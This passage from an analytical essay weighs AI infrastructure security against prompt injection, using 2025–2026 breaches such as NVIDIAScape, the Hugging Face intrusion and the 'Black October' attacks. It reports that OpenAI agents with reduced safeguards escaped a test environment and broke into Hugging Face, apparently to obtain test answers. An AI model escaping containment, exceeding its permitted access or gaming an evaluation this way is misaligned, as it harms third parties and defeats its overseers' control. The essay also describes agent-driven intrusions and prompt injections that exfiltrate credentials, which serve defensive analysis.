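No public reports of a real attack seem to have appeared since then. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of NVIDIAScape in July 2025, according to GCVE, but only a day after Wiz published the details. A 2026 catalog entry, HOL's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit for all platforms contains an Untrusted Search Path*, still doesn't mark the flaw as known to be exploited. The vulnerability tracker OffSeq had no reports of attacks on the newest flaw as of November 2026.

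That is some evidence that attackers haven't made much use of these flaws, though a careful intruder on a shared host might leave little to report. In late October 2026, EPSS, an automated system that forecasts which flaws attackers will exploit, gave NVIDIAScape about a 3% chance of being exploited within 30 days. According to GCVE, that was higher than about 88% of EPSS scores.

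## Do real attacks and other specialists support putting infrastructure first?

To decide whether infrastructure or prompts should rank higher, a security team needs to know how many attacks of each kind succeed per year and how much each success costs on average. Multiplying the two gives the expected yearly loss. Good public figures for either are hard to find, but invented ones are enough to show that the ranking depends on the organization.

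Suppose one company rents GPU servers to strangers and also runs a small support chatbot. Another rents its model from a large provider and runs an agent that reads and answers customers' email. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Successful attacks per year | Cost of each | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU provider: infrastructure | 0.1 (one in ten years) | $20 million | $2 million |
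| GPU provider: prompt injection | 2 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Email agent company: infrastructure | 0.05 (one in twenty years) | $1 million | $50,000 |
| Email agent company: prompt injection | 3 | $100,000 | $300,000 |

The GPU provider should worry about infrastructure first, and the email company about prompts. But what a team should work on first also depends on how much of the loss it can prevent. If the email company could remove most of its infrastructure risk in a week, and no available product reliably stopped prompt injection, it might sensibly start with infrastructure.

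Most organizations are probably more like the email company. 71% of organizations have at least one AI copilot, while only 21% operate ten or more managed models, according to SiliconANGLE's (2026) description of a Wiz report from April. Far fewer rent out servers where strangers run code.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, an attacker broke into Hugging Face, where Wiz had run its doctored GPT-2 two years earlier. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software to run code on a server. The attacker took over the underlying machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face confirmed that the attacker had accessed some internal datasets and service credentials, but found no tampering with public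 models, datasets or Spaces.

An autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole attack. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed it, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking ability. According to Fortune (2026), the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face was still checking for harm to customers when it published its disclosure. OpenAI later reported that the agents had reached private user data and private code there.

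Hugging Face describes a failure of the barrier between a user's upload and the company's own systems, not one customer breaking into another's container. The attack was close to what Tamari's team demonstrated in 2024. In both cases, an uploaded file ran code, and borrowed credentials then gave further access. The attack suggests that his point about models being code also applies to some datasets.

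The agents had also used a container at Modal, a company that rents out computing power, where a customer had left a service open to anyone on the internet. Tenant isolation held in that case, and Modal told Fortune that its platform "was not compromised in any way".

The Hugging Face attack supports Tamari's view of how attackers get in, but not his view of what is hype. It was an AI-based attack, and it happened because models did something their developer didn't intend. It wasn't the only AI-based attack that month. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that the security company Sysdig had found ransomware, run by an AI agent, that specifically targeted trained models on company networks. Such models are expensive to replace, and their owners may have no backup.

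### "Black October"

Criminals carried out the October attacks. In the Wiz post *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) listed nine companies that disclosed incidents that month: Fireworks AI, Andromeda, Zeabur, Lightning AI, OpenCode, Railway, Warp, CommandCode and Northflank. In *Agentic Attacks*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) counted twenty more related incidents by 23 November.

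The attackers mostly wanted keys that give access to AI models. Using someone else's access to run models at their expense is called LLMjacking. There is a market for stolen keys, and some buyers may want them for distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches. On 6 October, it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the intruder reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". The second breach began at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reports that on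 24 October the attackers used that provider to reach the machines and more customer data.

*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's bulletin, says the incomplete models included unfinished weights. This makes the incident a rare public case of an intruder reaching customers' weights at a hosting company. Fireworks had no evidence that prompts or outputs leaked from its live inference service, but Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says the exposed data included stored chat transcripts from under 1% of Notion's workspaces. Notion had used Fireworks to classify chats for a feature that shows customers how they use AI.

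Two other Fireworks customers had worse problems. David (2026) writes in *Fireworks AI Breach* that an attacker used Fireworks's valid credentials to read driver's license data in a cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks, without setting off Uber's alerts. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from coding agents. The records contained other credentials, which led to a tampered extension in Cursor's copy of an extension marketplace.

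Railway, which hosts software for other companies, is the clearest case of failed isolation. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) explain in *Incident Report* that Railway prepared several customers' programs on the same virtual machine, supposedly fully isolated from one another. On 20 October, an attacker used an unknown flaw to partly escape this isolation and read some files on the machine. One file held a credential meant only for finishing builds, but Railway's internal task system also accepted it. This let the attacker read records of other customers' builds, including some of their secrets.

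The attacker also obtained a copy of Railway's internal code and searched it for more ways in. Railway replaced the stolen credential the same day but did not remove the attacker until the next morning. By then the attacker had decrypted secrets from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Tamari's team had found a similar weakness in Hugging Face's build stage in 2024.

| Victim | How the attacker got in | What the attacker reached | Did tenant isolation fail? |
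|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Malicious dataset | Internal datasets, credentials, private user data and code | The barrier between uploads and internal systems did |
| Fireworks AI | Internal credentials, then a cloud provider | Billing data, secrets, datasets, unfinished models | Not reported |
| Zeabur | Credentials | 321,810 accounts | Not reported |
| OpenCode | A "legacy system" | Keys to AI models | Not reported |
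| Railway | Flaw on shared build machines | Secrets from up to 1.85% of workspaces | Partly |
| Warp | An outside vendor | AI agent logs and usage data | Not reported |

The Zeabur figure comes from Lojo (2026), in *Zeabur Breach Exposes 321,810 Accounts*. Lightning AI also blamed stolen credentials, while Read and McCarthy give no cause for Andromeda, CommandCode or Northflank. Of the six October victims with a stated cause, three blamed credentials, and only Railway's breach was a failure of isolation.

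All six attacks came through infrastructure in the broad sense, and no victim blamed prompt injection. This is good evidence for Tamari's general claim, but weaker evidence for his advice that "isolation is the key". Giving every customer a virtual machine wouldn't stop someone who already holds the provider's own credentials. Wiz's PEACH framework covers credentials under hygiene, so the team hadn't overlooked them, but the team gave them less prominence than container escapes.

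Whether all of this counts as AI infrastructure is also debatable. Fireworks runs models, but Railway hosts ordinary software, and the attackers targeted it because its customers stored their AI keys there. Cooper (2026) wrote in *Security Disclosure* that the attackers were going after platform companies to compromise AI inference providers. A security team that looked only at the servers running its models could easily have missed a key stored with Railway.

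### What Wiz's figures can and can't show

Wiz has published figures on the follow-on attacks. Read and McCarthy traced two stolen company keys to one of the October breaches. Someone tested both within 30 minutes of the reported theft. In one case, the thief waited four days and then made about 800,000 calls to AI models over 30 hours, around 90% of which succeeded. McCarthy and Ramati add that requests to Wiz's incident response team for help had tripled.

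The costs are large, though not yet catastrophic for most victims. Railway says attackers ran up $740,000 in charges on its customers' stolen keys, according to eSecurity Planet's *Railway Breach Leads to $740,000 in Fraudulent AI Charges* (2026). Greig quotes researchers at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant, who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day and as much as $1 million at some organizations. One victim, Zeabur, is shutting down because of its breach.

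These figures show that infrastructure attacks are frequent and expensive, but not that prompt injection is less so. Wiz counts the breaches it hears about, but doesn't say how many attempts failed, and it has no matching count for prompt injection attacks. Wiz's *Cloud Threats Retrospective 2026* (2026) found that "classic weaknesses" were still the main factor in cloud attacks in 2025, but a collection of cloud break-ins will contain mostly cloud weaknesses. It probably wouldn't include a case where an email agent forwarded a confidential message to a stranger.

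### Who agrees with Tamari?

Tamari's colleagues at Wiz agree with him most openly. Other Wiz speakers have dropped the "also" from Luttwak's remark and said that "AI security is infrastructure security". These aren't independent opinions, since they all work for the same company and draw on the same break-ins.

Aaron Holmes of The Information is an outsider, but he is a reporter rather than a security specialist, and he was writing about Wiz's own research. He compared infrastructure risks with Skynet, not with prompt attacks, so his view isn't evidence against worrying about prompts.

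Jaime Blasco, chief technology officer of Nudge Security, offers more independent support, although he too works for a security vendor. In May 2026 Braintrust, which makes software for testing AI applications, had a breach that may have exposed customers' AI keys. Blasco told SecurityWeek that every such tool becomes a "credential warehouse" and that attackers now treat these warehouses as prime targets. The October attacks fit that description well. He worries about where keys are stored, which is again closer to hygiene than to isolation.

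### Who puts prompts first?

Hardly anyone seems to have answered Tamari or Wiz by name. The specialists who put prompts first are mostly making their own case, and Tamari's replies to them below are hypothetical.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first on its 2025 list for applications built on large language models. Supply-chain risks come third, but because the list is about applications, a container escape at a hosting company is largely outside its scope. The ranking also relies heavily on expert judgment, so it doesn't establish which kind of attack does more damage. Still, most companies build or buy applications and don't host models for others, so OWASP's list may be more relevant to them.

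Sander Schulhoff, who runs competitions in tricking AI models, argues that developers can't patch a model's susceptibility to being tricked the way they patch a software bug. NVIDIA can stop a particular attack by fixing its toolkit, but an attacker can reword a malicious instruction that a model has been trained to refuse. If he is right, prompt injection will last longer than any single infrastructure flaw, which is a serious reason to put prompt injection first.

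Tamari could reply that because nobody can fix prompt injection, teams should limit what a fooled model can reach, and that this is infrastructure work. It means giving an agent few credentials and running it where it can do little damage. I think that is his best reply, but it concedes a lot, because the team would be doing the infrastructure work partly to contain prompt injection. Infrastructure is also harder to patch than the contrast with prompt injection suggests. NVIDIA's toolkit kept needing new patches, and no patch would have helped against Fireworks's stolen credentials.

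Simon Willison has publicly documented many successful attacks on chatbots and agents, including products from several of the largest technology companies. He warns that an agent becomes dangerous when it can access private data, read text from strangers and send information out, all of which an email agent is designed to do.

Many of Willison's cases are researchers' demonstrations, and the companies usually fixed the specific weakness after hearing about it. Tamari could reply that infrastructure attacks now have real victims. That reply would have been weak before 2026, because his own evidence also consisted of researchers' demonstrations. It is much stronger after October, though it could weaken again as companies give agents more to do.

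### Agents connect the two risks

Choosing between securing infrastructure and defending against malicious prompts makes less sense when an agent holds credentials. A prompt injection hidden in a web page could make a coding agent send a password file to an attacker, who could then break in as easily as with a password stolen through a container escape.

Attackers can also break in by other means first and use prompts afterward. Luttwak told TechCrunch in September 2025 that attackers now find the AI tools a victim has installed and prompt them to hand over secrets. In the s1ngularity supply-chain attack of August 2025, for example, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular software development package, which then used the victims' own AI coding tools to search for passwords and keys.

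So Tamari's own company treats prompts as a current concern. The Cursor case shows another link between prompt and infrastructure security, since its agents' records contained working credentials that should have been removed. Removing them would have helped whether the thief got in through a prompt or a server.

### AI finds the old-school flaws

Attackers' apparent use of AI agents also complicates Tamari's contrast between old-school flaws and futuristic attacks. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp reported signs of a swarm of AI agents. Cooper and colleagues describe Railway's defense as "a contest of agent speed". McCarthy and Ramati trace many recent attacks to ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents to break into systems, and to similar tools. They stress that unrelated groups use ARTEX, so the attacks aren't one campaign.

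The observed agents were far from subtle. In one campaign, they tried stolen keys, sign-up pages and password resets at more than a dozen organizations, and labeled much of their activity as penetration testing. They were dangerous because they could try so many ordinary weaknesses at once.

Tamari's recent work supports the same conclusion. In October 2026 he co-wrote PHP2Shell, research that used AI to find flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. A notice in Wiz's *Key Takeaways* describes flaws in PHP's core engine that let attackers run code on a server or read parts of its memory. These are long-familiar types of flaw with no special connection to AI infrastructure.

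This makes his practical advice more urgent, because a weakness that once took an expert weeks to find may now take a machine much less time. But it undermines his 2024 and 2025 justification for that advice, because AI-based attacks are now a large part of why old-school flaws matter so much. These attacks also threaten ordinary software everywhere, so a team that took "AI infrastructure first" too literally could protect its GPU servers while an AI agent got in through its website.

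### Who profits from each answer?

Wiz sells cloud security, so it benefits when customers worry about cloud infrastructure. Its posts on the October attacks direct customers to its own advisories and detection tools. Its owner, Google, also sells incident response through Mandiant. The affected companies confirmed and fixed the flaws, so these interests don't make the break-ins less real. The bias is more likely to affect which risks Wiz studies and how it ranks them, and the ranking has the least evidence behind it.

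Vendors of prompt defenses have the opposite incentive. They benefit if customers believe both that prompt injection is the main danger and that a filter can stop it. Schulhoff accepts the first belief but rejects the second, which is awkward for those vendors, although he earns money from teaching people about these attacks. Some companies, such as Palo Alto Networks, profit either way. Its Unit 42 team investigated the Fireworks breach, and it also sells protection against prompt injection.

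The victims also have an interest in how an attack is explained, because a company looks less careless if it can blame a swarm of AI agents or an outside provider. Railway's report is more convincing than most because much of it is embarrassing to the company. Railway admits that customers shared build machines that had an isolation flaw, and that an internal system accepted a credential it should have rejected.
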